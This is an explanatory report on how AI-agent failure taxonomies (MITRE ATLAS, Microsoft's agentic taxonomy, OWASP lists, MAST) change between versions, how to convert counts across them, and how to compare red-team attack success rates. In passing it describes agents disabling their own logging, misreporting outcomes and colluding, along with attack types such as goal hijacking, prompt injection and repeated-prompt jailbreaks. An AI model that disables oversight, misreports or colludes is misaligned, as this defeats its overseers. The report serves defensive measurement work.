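Since 2018, MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has kept numbered versions of ATT&CK, a much larger catalogue that describes how attackers break into computer systems. According to MITRE's *Version History*, each main release raises the first number, while small releases, mostly corrections, raise the number after the point. Most old versions remain online with the dates when they were current, so a reader of an old report can look up what its labels meant at the time.

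According to the notes for version 19, MITRE's *Updates* (2026), MITRE retires an entry by "revoking" it if another entry replaces it and by "deprecating" it if none does. For instance, MITRE revoked "Default Credentials" and named "Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials" as the replacement, so software can convert the old labels. Naming a single replacement would not work for a category that has been split. When MITRE divided "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in the same release, it published guidance for people making the transition.

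Retired categories can also return. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that an entry on malicious phone apps returned in version 20 that October. The entry had last appeared in version 11, which was current until October 2022. A team that followed the catalogue would have logged no such cases for four years, even if the attacks had continued. Because a retired category may return, a team should never reuse its code for something else.

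ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent catalogue for attacks on AI systems. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists its data files, which have a version number for each release and a change log. Version 5.0.0, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all of them about agents or the data they draw on. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and printed the old name beside the new one. Printing both names is good practice, but the new name sounds broader, since an attacker could get an agent to call a tool without compromising the tool. MITRE's notes list the entry only as "updated", so a team with old labels should compare the two definitions before treating the change as only a new name.

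The website had its own number, 4.6.0, in the same release. Anyone who cites ATLAS should therefore give the version of the data.

In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. Defenders get new entries sooner, but not all users adopt every release. ThreatConnect, a security software company, moved its product from version 4.9.1 straight to 5.5.0. It counts 97 techniques in 5.5.0 and 66 in 5.0.0, so two organisations that both use ATLAS may be working from very different lists. A team that counts failures can ignore the monthly releases while a campaign is running and adopt the latest one at its next review.

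### Emergency additions

Sometimes a new kind of failure has to be addressed before the next review. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents that act without continuous supervision, appeared in January 2026 and soon had security problems. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes an investigation that MITRE published on February 9. MITRE's analysts mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for the techniques attackers depended on most.

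Defenders quickly needed shared names for what was happening, but a category written in a few weeks from incidents around one product may describe that product more than a general kind of failure. A team can limit this risk by adding the emergency category as a provisional flag beside the label from the frozen version. Suppose that halfway through a campaign of 100 failures, coders meet an agent that switches off its own logging. They label it "unauthorised access", as the frozen version requires, and add the flag "disables logging". If six cases have the flag at the end, the team can report those six, and the other counts still follow one set of rules. If the flag proves useless, the team can delete it without relabelling anything.

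Even a provisional flag should have a written definition, at least one real trace as an example, and a rule that separates it from the nearest existing category. The team should record who approved the flag and when, then search the cases under "other" and under the nearest category for earlier examples, because the first case someone notices is often not the first to occur. At the next scheduled review, the team should make the flag a full category, merge it into an existing one, or remove it.

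It also helps to state how strong the evidence is. Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has given ATLAS techniques one of three maturity levels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A technique can move up a level without a change to its definition, so the maintainers of an agent taxonomy could add a similar field and update it during a campaign.

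### Microsoft's taxonomy from version 1.0 to version 2.0

Microsoft has fully revised its list of agent failures once. Version 1.0, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025), was largely forward-looking. It drew on tests of existing agents, reviews of code and designs, and research on systems not yet built. It listed 27 failure modes and sorted them by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are "novel", meaning unique to agents, or already exist in other AI systems. Microsoft called the list a first iteration when it was released.

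Microsoft gives four reasons for version 2.0, which added the seven new categories in June 2026. Three concern technology: open-source agent frameworks spread quickly, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into products. The fourth is the evidence from a year of red teaming.

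These reasons affect old data differently. If a new category covers a technology that hardly anyone used in early 2025, there may have been no cases then, but if it draws a finer distinction, earlier cases were probably filed under other names. Microsoft's announcement doesn't map the old categories to the new ones, so the last column below is an interpretation of the two sets of definitions. "Cross-domain prompt injection" is Microsoft's term for instructions that reach an agent through outside material, such as a document.

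| New category | What it covers | Where version 1.0 could have placed a case |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component brings in instructions that alter the agent's behaviour | Function compromise, cross-domain prompt injection |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's final goal | Agent compromise, cross-domain prompt injection |
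| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent gains power by claiming a false identity or permissions that it lacks | Agent compromise, agent impersonation |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Content on a screen misleads the agent | Cross-domain prompt injection |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps | Memory poisoning, cross-domain prompt injection |
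| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools | Function compromise |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how it works internally | No clear category |

Microsoft says that visual attacks had no meaningful precedent in version 1.0. The type of agent was new to the list, but the old definition of cross-domain prompt injection covered any data source containing instructions, and a screen is a data source. Some earlier visual attacks could therefore be classified under that label.

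Disclosure may have been missing because Bryan and colleagues left out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless the agent setting added something new. Microsoft now argues that the agent setting does add a new risk, because internal details that are mostly embarrassing when a chatbot reveals them can help an attacker plan against an agent.

The new categories also overlap. Suppose an agent installs a plugin from a public registry, and instructions in the plugin's description change the agent's goal. This is a supply chain compromise because of where the plugin came from, plugin abuse because of the channel, and goal hijacking because of the effect. Coders limited to one label could reasonably choose any of the three. Recording source, channel and effect in separate fields would remove most of the disagreement.

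### Separating goal hijacking from agent compromise

Goal hijacking is the hardest of the seven categories to apply to old data. Bryan and colleagues defined agent compromise as an attacker using their own instructions or model to take over an existing agent, break its guardrails and introduce something malicious. Microsoft now separates the aim of redirecting an agent's goal from the mechanism of a compromise, but its definition of goal hijacking includes the words "without fully compromising the underlying agent".

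Coders can read this in two ways. If mechanism and aim are separate questions, one case can have both labels. The hypothetical team with 40 compromises in spring would still count 40 in autumn, with 12 of them also marked as goal hijacking. Its count falls to 28 only if "without fully compromising" makes the categories exclusive. A team that adopts version 2.0 has to choose one reading, and if it chooses the exclusive one, it also needs a rule for when a compromise is "full".

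Rereading only the old compromise cases would miss some earlier hijackings. Version 1.0 treated an agent's pursuit of an unwanted purpose as an effect, called "agent misalignment", and listed it as a possible result of each of the six novel security failures, so an earlier hijacking could be filed under any of them. It could also be filed under cross-domain prompt injection, particularly if it broke no guardrails and so didn't meet the old definition of compromise. A team that recorded effects in a separate field can search for "agent misalignment" and reread those cases first.

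The old category was also ambiguous because version 1.0 treats agent compromise both as a category and as a result of other failures. For example, a "multi-agent jailbreak", in which several agents' exchanges together defeat the safeguards, is a separate category whose main impact is agent compromise. Coders might therefore disagree about whether to label such a case by its cause, as a multi-agent jailbreak, or by its result, as agent compromise.

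Even within version 1.0, one category has two names. The overview calls it "function compromise and malicious functions", while the detailed entry calls it "tool compromise". Two coders working from different pages could create two rows for the same failure. A permanent code for each category would prevent this.

The announcement uses phrases such as "high frequency" to describe how often failures occurred and gives no counts. Its summary of the red-team findings discusses only two of the seven additions, session context contamination and capability disclosure. The other five may rest on equally good evidence, but readers would need something like ATLAS's maturity levels to know. Microsoft doesn't say whether it merged, renamed or retired any of the original 27, so the new total is 34 only if all of them remain. It advises red teams to test for all seven additions, so counts of these failures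 will rise at first simply because people have started looking for them.

### The OWASP lists for 2025 and 2026

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models changed much less between 2025 and 2026. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP gives the 2026 list. All ten entries from 2025 have a counterpart in it, and nine keep the same subject and much the same name.

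| Entry in 2025 | Position in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| System prompt leakage | 7 | 8, as "hidden context exposure" |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
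| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |

The positions mainly reflect experts' priorities, so the drop for improper output handling doesn't mean that it has become less common.

The change from "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" renames the category and widens its definition. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Hidden context also includes descriptions of the model's tools and policy information that users aren't supposed to see. Agents typically receive more of this material than simple chatbots do, so the broader category makes sense. If a team had 20 old cases of leaked system prompts and 15 in which an agent revealed only its tool descriptions, it would count 20 cases under the old category and 35 under the new one.

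Every old case still belongs in the new category, so this widening is easier to handle than most. The team can continue the old series by tagging the cases that involve a system prompt and counting only those. It should also check "sensitive information disclosure", where coders using the old list may have put the 15 tool-description cases. Moving them would lower that category's count by 15 even though its name and position are unchanged. The new category's boundary may also be hard to apply, since most of the incidents that language models filed under it in the OWASP incident analysis didn't belong there.

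The year in a list's title isn't enough to identify the list. OWASP (2025) published a separate "Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026" on December 9, 2025, eight months before the 2026 list for language-model applications. A report that cites "the OWASP 2026 categories" could be referring to either list. OWASP has also mapped the newer list to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS. Because ATLAS changes every month, a mapping to it needs version numbers for both the OWASP list and ATLAS.

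### Measuring taxonomy drift

Some revisions are supposed to leave a category's meaning alone, for example when a team rewrites a definition to make it clearer. Reynolds proposes a way to check whether it worked. Taxonomy drift is the share of unchanged units whose category changes under such a revision:

drift = units whose category changes / all units labelled under both versions

Drift is worth reporting for each category as well as overall, because overall drift can be low even when one category changes a lot. Suppose coders label 200 old traces with both the old and new wording of "misreports the outcome". Ten of the 40 traces that had the label lose it and two others gain it. Overall drift is 12 out of 200, or 6 per cent, but the category's count falls by a fifth, from 40 to 32. Reynolds also recommends reporting drift separately for each dimension of a taxonomy, because moving a case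 to another type of harm is different from moving it to another cause.

If the team counted every new name as a change, deliberately splitting a category would look like a great deal of drift. The team should first combine the new categories and then check whether the combined category covers the same cases as the original.

Some labels would change even without a revision, because coders are never perfectly consistent. If the same coders relabel the 200 traces with the old wording and change 9 labels, the new wording may have caused few of the 12 changes. Reynolds's pilot involved no revision of the taxonomy, so it provides no figure for normal drift, and a team needs to measure its own baseline.

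Reynolds excludes any case where the model itself responds differently, whether because of a new model version, a new configuration or a reworded prompt. The invented counts below show why. A team runs an old and a new agent on the same 500 tasks and labels both sets of traces under both versions of its codebook.

| Misreports found | Codebook 1.0 | Codebook 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80 | 60 |
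| New agent | 60 | 45 |

If the team had labelled only the old agent's traces under 1.0 and only the new agent's under 2.0, it would have reported a fall from 80 to 45, or 44 per cent. Under either codebook, the new agent misreports a quarter less often than the old one, and the rest of the apparent improvement comes from the revised definition. A change in the agent's behaviour calls for testing the agent again, while drift calls for repairing the definition or marking a break in the data. To separate the two effects, the team has to store the original traces and relabel those. If it reran the old agent on the same tasks instead, the agent could behave differently, and the team would count some of that difference as drift.

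## Carrying counts across versions and between taxonomies

A team that has kept its original traces can also convert old counts to new categories by labeling one set of traces under both versions of the codebook and comparing the totals. Statisticians call this set a bridge sample. They have used the method for decades on death statistics, because the international list of causes of death changes about every ten years.

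### How death statistics crossed from one revision to the next

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) provides a code for every cause of death. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth for deaths in 1999. The number of categories grew from about 5,000 to about 8,000, and the rules for choosing the underlying cause from the conditions listed on a death certificate changed. Any jump in the number of deaths recorded for a given cause between 1998 and 1999 could therefore come from a change in disease or a change in coding.

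To separate the two, the US National Center for Health Statistics went back to the deaths of 1996, which it had already coded under the ninth revision, and coded them again under the tenth. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, report results for 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio from the same certificates:

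comparability ratio = deaths under the new version / deaths under the old version

| Cause | Ninth revision | Tenth revision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.70 |
| Septicemia (blood poisoning) | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.19 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.55 |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.00 |

Coders assign nearly a third fewer deaths to pneumonia under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases than under the ninth, mainly because a rule for choosing the underlying cause now covers many more conditions. Under that rule, when a death certificate lists pneumonia with another condition that could have led to it, coders choose the other condition. Changing an agent codebook's rule for choosing a primary label can shift counts in the same way.

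Applying the ratio changes the trend substantially. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7 per cent, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the unrounded ratio, 0.6982, gives 64,144, which reduces the fall to 0.7 per cent.

Rankings also changed. When Anderson and colleagues ranked the leading causes of the same set of 1996 deaths under each revision, Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten at number eight and chronic liver disease dropped out. A team that publishes its ten most common agent failures should expect similar changes after revising its categories.

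A category can have a ratio of 1.00 even when many cases have moved in and out of it, if the two numbers are about equal. The study's standard error for kidney cancer implies that roughly 220 deaths left the category and about as many joined it. A team should therefore publish the full table of old labels against new ones, as well as the ratios.

Bridge coding also requires the groups being compared to match. The old published list of causes had a single entry for accidents and the adverse effects of medical care, while the new list separates them. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, warn that a ratio between the old and new entries would mix the change in coding with the change in grouping. The statisticians therefore first regrouped the old codes to fit the new list. A few new categories have no ratio because they had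 no equivalent old codes.

The deaths missing from the 2001 study were mostly those that were hard to code. Software did most of the recoding and rejected about 20 per cent of the records, and people had time to code only 13,703 of the rejects by hand. Anderson and colleagues thought this would seriously bias few of the ratios, and they withheld ratios for causes with too little data. A team classifying agent harms would have the same problem if it used a language model to label its bridge sample and then left out every trace marked "cannot tell", because many of those traces probably lie near the boundary that the revision moved.

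A later version of the file has both codes for all but 0.9 per cent of 2,318,212 records. Some of the gaps exist because the center lost the original input files. In other cases, a state corrected the certificate after the first submission, but the correction never reached the file that the software used for the tenth revision. The two codes would have been based on different evidence. Coders of a bridge sample likewise need to see exactly the same trace under both versions.

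### A bridge for agent compromise

Microsoft's revised taxonomy separated goal hijacking from agent compromise, but Microsoft did not publish a mapping for old cases. A team that adopts the new version can measure how the split changes its counts by relabeling old traces. For example, a hypothetical team relabels the 200 traces from its last red-team campaign, giving each one a single primary label so that no trace counts in both categories.

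| Old label | New: agent compromise | New: goal hijacking | New: other categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Other categories | 0 | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 110 | 200 |

The comparability ratio for agent compromise is 50 / 80, or 0.625. Forty of the 200 traces (20 per cent) change label. This isn't taxonomy drift, because the team meant to change the categories. Goal hijacking has no ratio because it has no old count, but the team now knows that the last campaign had 40 cases of it.

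The next campaign also produces 200 traces, and the coders find 60 agent compromises under the new version. A chart of the published counts would show a fall from 80 to 60, or 25 per cent. Under the new definition, the count rose from 50 to 60, or 20 per cent. The second comparison is correct because it applies one definition to both campaigns.

The share of compromises rose from 25 to 30 per cent, but this doesn't show that agents have become easier to compromise. If each trace is an independent attempt, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 14. The team can say that the apparent improvement came from the revision, but it can't yet tell whether the actual rate of compromise changed.

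The ratio has its own sampling error, which matters when the team applies it to traces that nobody has relabelled. With 80 old cases, its 95 per cent interval is about 0.52 to 0.73. If an earlier campaign recorded 120 agent compromises, multiplying by 0.625 gives 75, but coders could keep anywhere from about 59 to 91 of them in the category. *AgentRx* reports a pace of about 22 minutes per trace, at which rereading all 120 would take 44 hours. Rereading is often a better use of time than refining the ratio, at least for a category that only loses cases. Ratios are more useful when a team has many thousands of old traces or has had to delete them.

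### Coder error in the bridge

The ratio from a bridge sample also reflects any change in coders. If the team's current coders relabelled the 200 traces under the old version, they might find 72 agent compromises where the previous coders recorded 80. The ratio for the revision alone would then be 50 / 72, or 0.69, and the rest of the drop to 0.625 would come from the change of coders. The lower ratio is still the right one for converting the old coders' counts into the new coders' counts. But another team that used it would be adjusting for differences between the first team's coders as well as for the revision.

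To fix this, the same people should label the bridge sample under both versions, some weeks apart. They should label half the traces under the old version first and the other half under the new version first, so that practice doesn't favour either version. The team should also measure agreement under the new version before it trusts a small change. In the example, ten hijackings wrongly filed as compromises would account for the whole rise from 50 to 60.

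Errors of this sort affected the death statistics too. The ratio for bacterial sepsis in newborns was 0.91, but Anderson and colleagues traced the apparent decline mainly to mistakes in the new coding software, and expected the tenth revision to increase the category once these were corrected. Local rules also changed the ratios. Under the tenth revision, a road accident counted as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate made clear that a motor vehicle was involved, which gave a ratio of 0.85. US officials decided that an accident on a road or highway was enough, which raised the ratio to 0.98. Some states may have published figures without that change. Two laboratories that both report using version 2.0 of a taxonomy can likewise need different ratios if each has added its own rules for borderline cases.

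### Why a ratio may not transfer to other systems

A comparability ratio is an average over the cases in the bridge sample, so it depends on the mix. The 80 old compromises in the example might have come from two kinds of agent:

| | Old count | Kept under the new version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email agents | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Coding agents | 30 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Both | 80 | 50 | 0.625 |

In this invented case, attackers usually redirect an email agent's goal without taking the agent over, so more of its cases move to goal hijacking. Another old campaign might also have 80 compromises, but with 20 from email agents and 60 from coding agents. The new version would keep 10 of the email cases and 50 of the coding cases, 60 in total, while the overall ratio of 0.625 predicts 50. An analyst who used that ratio would undercount by ten, even though both codebooks and all the coders had stayed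 the same.

The mix can change within a few years in one country. The ninth revision coded a death certified as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia, while the tenth codes it as Alzheimer's disease. Doctors used such terms more often after 1996. In two years, deaths coded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while those coded as Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio for Alzheimer's disease, which was 1.55 based on 1996 deaths, would have been at least 1.69 based on 1998 deaths and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 based on 1999 deaths. The CDC, the health center's parent agency, also warns against applying the national ratios to specific age, race or sex groups, because the causes of death differ between them.

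Agents change faster than causes of death do, so a team should draw its bridge sample from the last traces before the switch and, if it has enough cases, calculate a separate ratio for each kind of system. Small numbers soon make these ratios imprecise. The double-coded data under the ninth revision included only 33 deaths from syphilis, and the interval around their ratio of 0.64 runs from 0.40 to 0.87.

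### Crosswalks

A bridge requires traces that have been labelled under both taxonomies. When two teams have built their taxonomies separately, they rarely have such traces, so people compare the definitions instead and produce a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of the other.

For example, one laboratory might log all failed tool calls under a single heading. The taxonomy in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* separates calls where the agent supplied a wrong argument ("tool misuse") from valid calls to an outside service that was down ("external API/tool failure").

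| Relation | Example | What happens to the count |
|---|---|---|
| One to one | "Unauthorised access" and "access without permission", with the same definition | It carries over |
| One to many | "Failed tool call" becomes "tool misuse" or "external API/tool failure" | Someone has to reread the cases to divide them |
| Many to one | The same two categories become "failed tool call" | The counts combine, with any trace that has both labels counted once |
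| No match | "Collusion between agents", in a taxonomy for agents that work alone | The count is unknown, not zero |

This table omits the most common relation, in which two categories share a name and most of their cases but have different boundaries, like the strict and loose versions of "misreports the outcome". Crosswalks usually list such a pair as one to one, so a reader who sees only the crosswalk can't tell that the counts will differ.

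Fixed shares are an unreliable way to divide a count when one category maps to several. If 60 per cent of failed tool calls in some sample were tool misuse, an analyst could assign 54 of 90 cases to that category. That share is a comparability ratio, and it will be wrong for a system whose outside services are less reliable than those in the sample.

### Testing a crosswalk on real cases

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, from October 2026, contains one of the few tests of a crosswalk against individual failures. It sorts 397 failure records from academic papers and 1,196 failure episodes from software projects on GitHub into 65 detailed types. Whenever the researchers added, split, merged or renamed a type, they went back over the records they had already coded, so the final counts all follow one version and need no ratios to convert between versions.

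They then mapped their 65 types to the 14 failure modes of MAST, the taxonomy derived from traces of multi-agent systems. Types with no MAST counterpart account for 63 per cent of the GitHub episodes and 67 per cent of the literature records. These shares are close, but the two sets of records contain very different mixes of failures. Failures of outside services and tools make up 26 per cent of the GitHub episodes and 3 per cent of the literature records.

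The researchers also took 50 random episodes and judged for each one whether MAST could express it. The mapping had put 33 of the 50 outside MAST. The case-by-case check put 39 outside, and the two methods agreed on only 36 episodes. Only one set of counts fits those totals:

| | Case check: fits MAST | Case check: does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping: has a counterpart | 7 | 10 | 17 |
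| Mapping: no counterpart | 4 | 29 | 33 |
| Total | 11 | 39 | 50 |

Cohen's kappa is only about 0.32, despite agreement of 72 per cent. The mapping was much better at identifying what MAST leaves out than what it covers. A team using it to convert these 50 episodes would have assigned 17 to MAST categories, including 10 that didn't belong in any, and missed 4 that did. With so few cases, the true share of correct conversions could be from about 20 to 65 per cent, and some of the case-by-case judgements may be wrong. Even with that uncertainty, the mapping is a poor basis for carrying counts over.

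A likely reason is that a type's definition can match a MAST mode while most episodes filed under that type involve something else. Comparing definitions can't reveal this mismatch, because it depends on which cases turn up.

Converting from MAST to the larger taxonomy works better than the reverse, at least on paper, because each of the 14 MAST modes corresponds to at least one of the 65 types. But the conversion would lose MAST's finer distinctions about how agents coordinate. The larger taxonomy's wider coverage doesn't make it better, since MAST is based on conversations among agents and there was little reason to include a category for an outside service that stops responding.

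### When a category changes its meaning

Another October 2026 study, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues), mapped its 20 failure modes to MAST and labelled each with one of four types of relation. The failure modes came from traces of more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations (their "principals"), such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. Each agent kept its own documents and instructions private.

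| Relation | Meaning | Modes | Example, with the nearest MAST mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | The failure occurs in both settings | 5 | An agent files its work before a peer it contacted has replied ("premature termination") |
| Sharper | MAST has a similar failure, but separate principals make it more acute | 6 | The lead agent never contacts a peer that holds material the task needs ("fail to ask for clarification") |
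| Reframed | The MAST mode changes meaning once each agent has its own principal | 2 | An agent tells the other side something its principal would keep private ("information withholding") |
| Native | MAST has no similar mode | 7 | Buyers' agents secretly agree not to bid against one another |

The "reframed" relation would cause the most serious errors in a conversion. In one run, a seller's agent in a lease negotiation was told not to reveal the lowest price its principal would accept, but it sent that figure, $350,000, to the buyer's agent while confirming the deal. The nearest MAST mode is "information withholding", which is the opposite act. MAST treats withholding as a failure because the agents in its setting work for the same side, whereas a negotiator is supposed to withhold its principal's limit from the other side.

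The other reframed mode has the same problem. In this mode, an agent follows a private instruction even after evidence shows that it shouldn't. For example, a security agent with orders to cover up an attack names a decoy computer in its report. The nearest MAST mode is "disobey task specification", although the agent failed by obeying. Software that converted each case to the nearest mode would count agents that revealed too much as withholding information, and agents that obeyed too readily as disobeying. For counting purposes, a reframed category should be treated as having no match.

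This leaves 11 of the 20 modes with a usable counterpart, and some of those 11 share the same one. For example, a lead agent that contacts nobody and one that asks a peer about the wrong material both map to "fail to ask for clarification". Shekkizhar and colleagues describe the mapping as approximate.

It also omits five of MAST's 14 modes. The researchers explain that three of them, such as "loss of conversation history", presuppose agents that share one process. They don't mention the other two, "task derailment" and "unaware of termination conditions". Someone converting MAST counts to the new taxonomy wouldn't know whether those two have no counterpart or whether the researchers overlooked them. A crosswalk should list every category on both sides and mark those without a counterpart "no match".

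Both studies map to MAST, but using it to convert one taxonomy to the other combines the errors of two crosswalks. If each crosswalk places 80 per cent of cases correctly, the two in sequence may place as few as 60 per cent correctly. The first step also loses any category that MAST lacks, even if both of the other taxonomies contain it.

### One standard taxonomy or several

A single taxonomy would make most of these conversions unnecessary. Agarwal and Nene argue for a standard way to document and analyse AI incidents, at least in critical infrastructure, partly because existing databases work poorly without one. A shared standard like the ICD lets countries compare their death rates, but putting its tenth revision into effect took a US team of medical epidemiologists, programmers and coding specialists more than seven years.

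Agents will probably change too soon for that effort to be worthwhile. If regulators had made MAST compulsory when it appeared in 2025, most of the GitHub episodes in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* would now be classified as "other". This is an unfair test of MAST, which was never meant to cover those episodes, but any list fixed that early would have had gaps.

The AI Incident Database has argued for multiple taxonomies since it released its first complete one. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) wrote that the database offers no "one canonical source of truth". For example, an engineer wants to know which component failed and a regulator wants to know who was hurt, so a single taxonomy would serve at least one of them badly.

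Sidhu and colleagues distinguish conflicting legal definitions of an incident from parallel taxonomies. Conflicting definitions create friction because they determine who has to report what, and governments must eventually reconcile them. Parallel taxonomies can be an advantage because people can use them to answer different questions about the same event.

Some disagreement would remain under any standard. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two independent taxonomies that coders had applied to them. They concluded that uncertainty is unavoidable in incident reports, including about causes, severity and the extent of harm. A standard list of causes won't help if a news story doesn't reveal why a system failed.

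Having several taxonomies does the least harm when they cover the same records. Incidents labeled under two taxonomies form a bridge sample that anyone can use to test a crosswalk between them. Two laboratories that each apply their own taxonomy to their own private traces have no such sample. The AI Incident Database is well placed to provide one, but so far no taxonomy covers all of its incidents. The database does try to keep out weak taxonomies. Under a policy on a test copy of its site, taxonomies should have a documented method and definitions clear enough to settle disputes, and preference goes to those whose owners will maintain them.

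A common minimum is a middle option between one standard and complete freedom, in which everyone records a few facts in the same way and keeps their own detailed categories. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop, McGregor (2026) called for many databases run by many organisations for many purposes, "all sharing their data", and listed common data fields among the tasks for the institute. The AI Incident Database has also planned an identifier that would let several databases recognise the same incident.

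The minimum record for an agent failure could be short: an identifier, the date, the system and its version, the unit of analysis, whether the case was a harm, a near miss or a test, and the name and version of the taxonomy behind each label. Teams could agree on these fields without first agreeing on what counts as deception. Readers could use the fields to see which comparisons to rule out, though the fields wouldn't make the category counts comparable.

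Adding a few broad categories to the minimum is harder to justify, though some evidence supports it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* froze its taxonomy and then applied it to 69 failures from later papers. All but one fitted, and the exception needed a new detailed type but no new top-level group. A second annotator also matched the original labels better, though only slightly, on the broad source of a failure (the agent, its surroundings or both) than on its detailed type, with kappas of 0.71 against 0.65 for GitHub and 0.79 against 0.72 for the literature. All four kappas are below 0.80.

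A shared bridge sample would probably help more. Several laboratories could each label the same few hundred traces in their own categories and publish the results. Readers could then count how many cases match across categories instead of guessing from the definitions. Laboratories may be unwilling to release real traces, so the set might have to include synthetic ones, and ratios from those may not hold for real systems. Ratios can also go out of date quickly, as the one for Alzheimer's disease did after two years, so the set would need new traces every year or so.

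## Comparing red-team campaigns and laboratories

People use the attack success rate, the share of its goals that a red team achieves, to rank systems and compare releases. Two laboratories can use identical categories and still publish rates that aren't comparable. One may give its red team a single attempt at each goal while the other allows several hundred, or a shared judge may make more errors on one laboratory's agents than on the other's.

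### Two conditions for a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates support conclusions about relative safety only if they validly measure comparable quantities.

They use a medical example to explain when quantities are comparable. If a trial compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part, because the two figures measure different things. Similarly, an attack success rate estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds, for goals drawn from a certain range, under certain conditions. If two campaigns differ in any of these, a larger sample won't make their rates comparable.

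Valid measurement requires goals that are harmful and a judge that recognises when the red team has achieved them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts written by other researchers to test whether models follow AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, 31 to 52 per cent of the prompts counted as successful attacks even when asked directly, with no attack. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. A red team that tests agents should likewise check that each of its goals, such as getting the agent to open a certain file, would break a rule the agent must follow.

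### One attempt against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own method and 31 per cent for a rival against the same Llama 2 model. The rival method refined a string of text over 500 steps, added it to the prompt, and took one response. Huang's method collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

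If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Huang's method could therefore have scored far higher than the method it was compared with even if each of its attempts was much less likely to succeed.

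To find out what the settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20 per cent, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. Prompts that had almost never worked began to work occasionally and others worked less often, so the average hardly changed. The best-of-49 rate rose because a prompt that works occasionally is likely to work at least once in 49 attempts.

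Converting a one-attempt rate into a ten-attempt rate also requires results for each goal, not just the average. Suppose two agents each fail on 10 per cent of single attempts. The first has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the goal, so an attacker who makes ten attempts per goal succeeds on 65 per cent of goals. The second always fails on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, so the attacker's success rate stays at 10 per cent.

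Repeating an unaltered prompt is a strong attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times at high temperature, at least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of the prompts. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88 per cent on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it works better than repeating the original prompt.

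The right number of attempts to measure, whether one or 392, depends on the attacker. Someone with easy access to a chatbot can keep trying, so the best of many attempts is a good measure of that risk. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page that an agent will read once gets a single attempt. A red team that logs every attempt can publish the success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts, and readers can choose the figure that fits the attacker they worry about.

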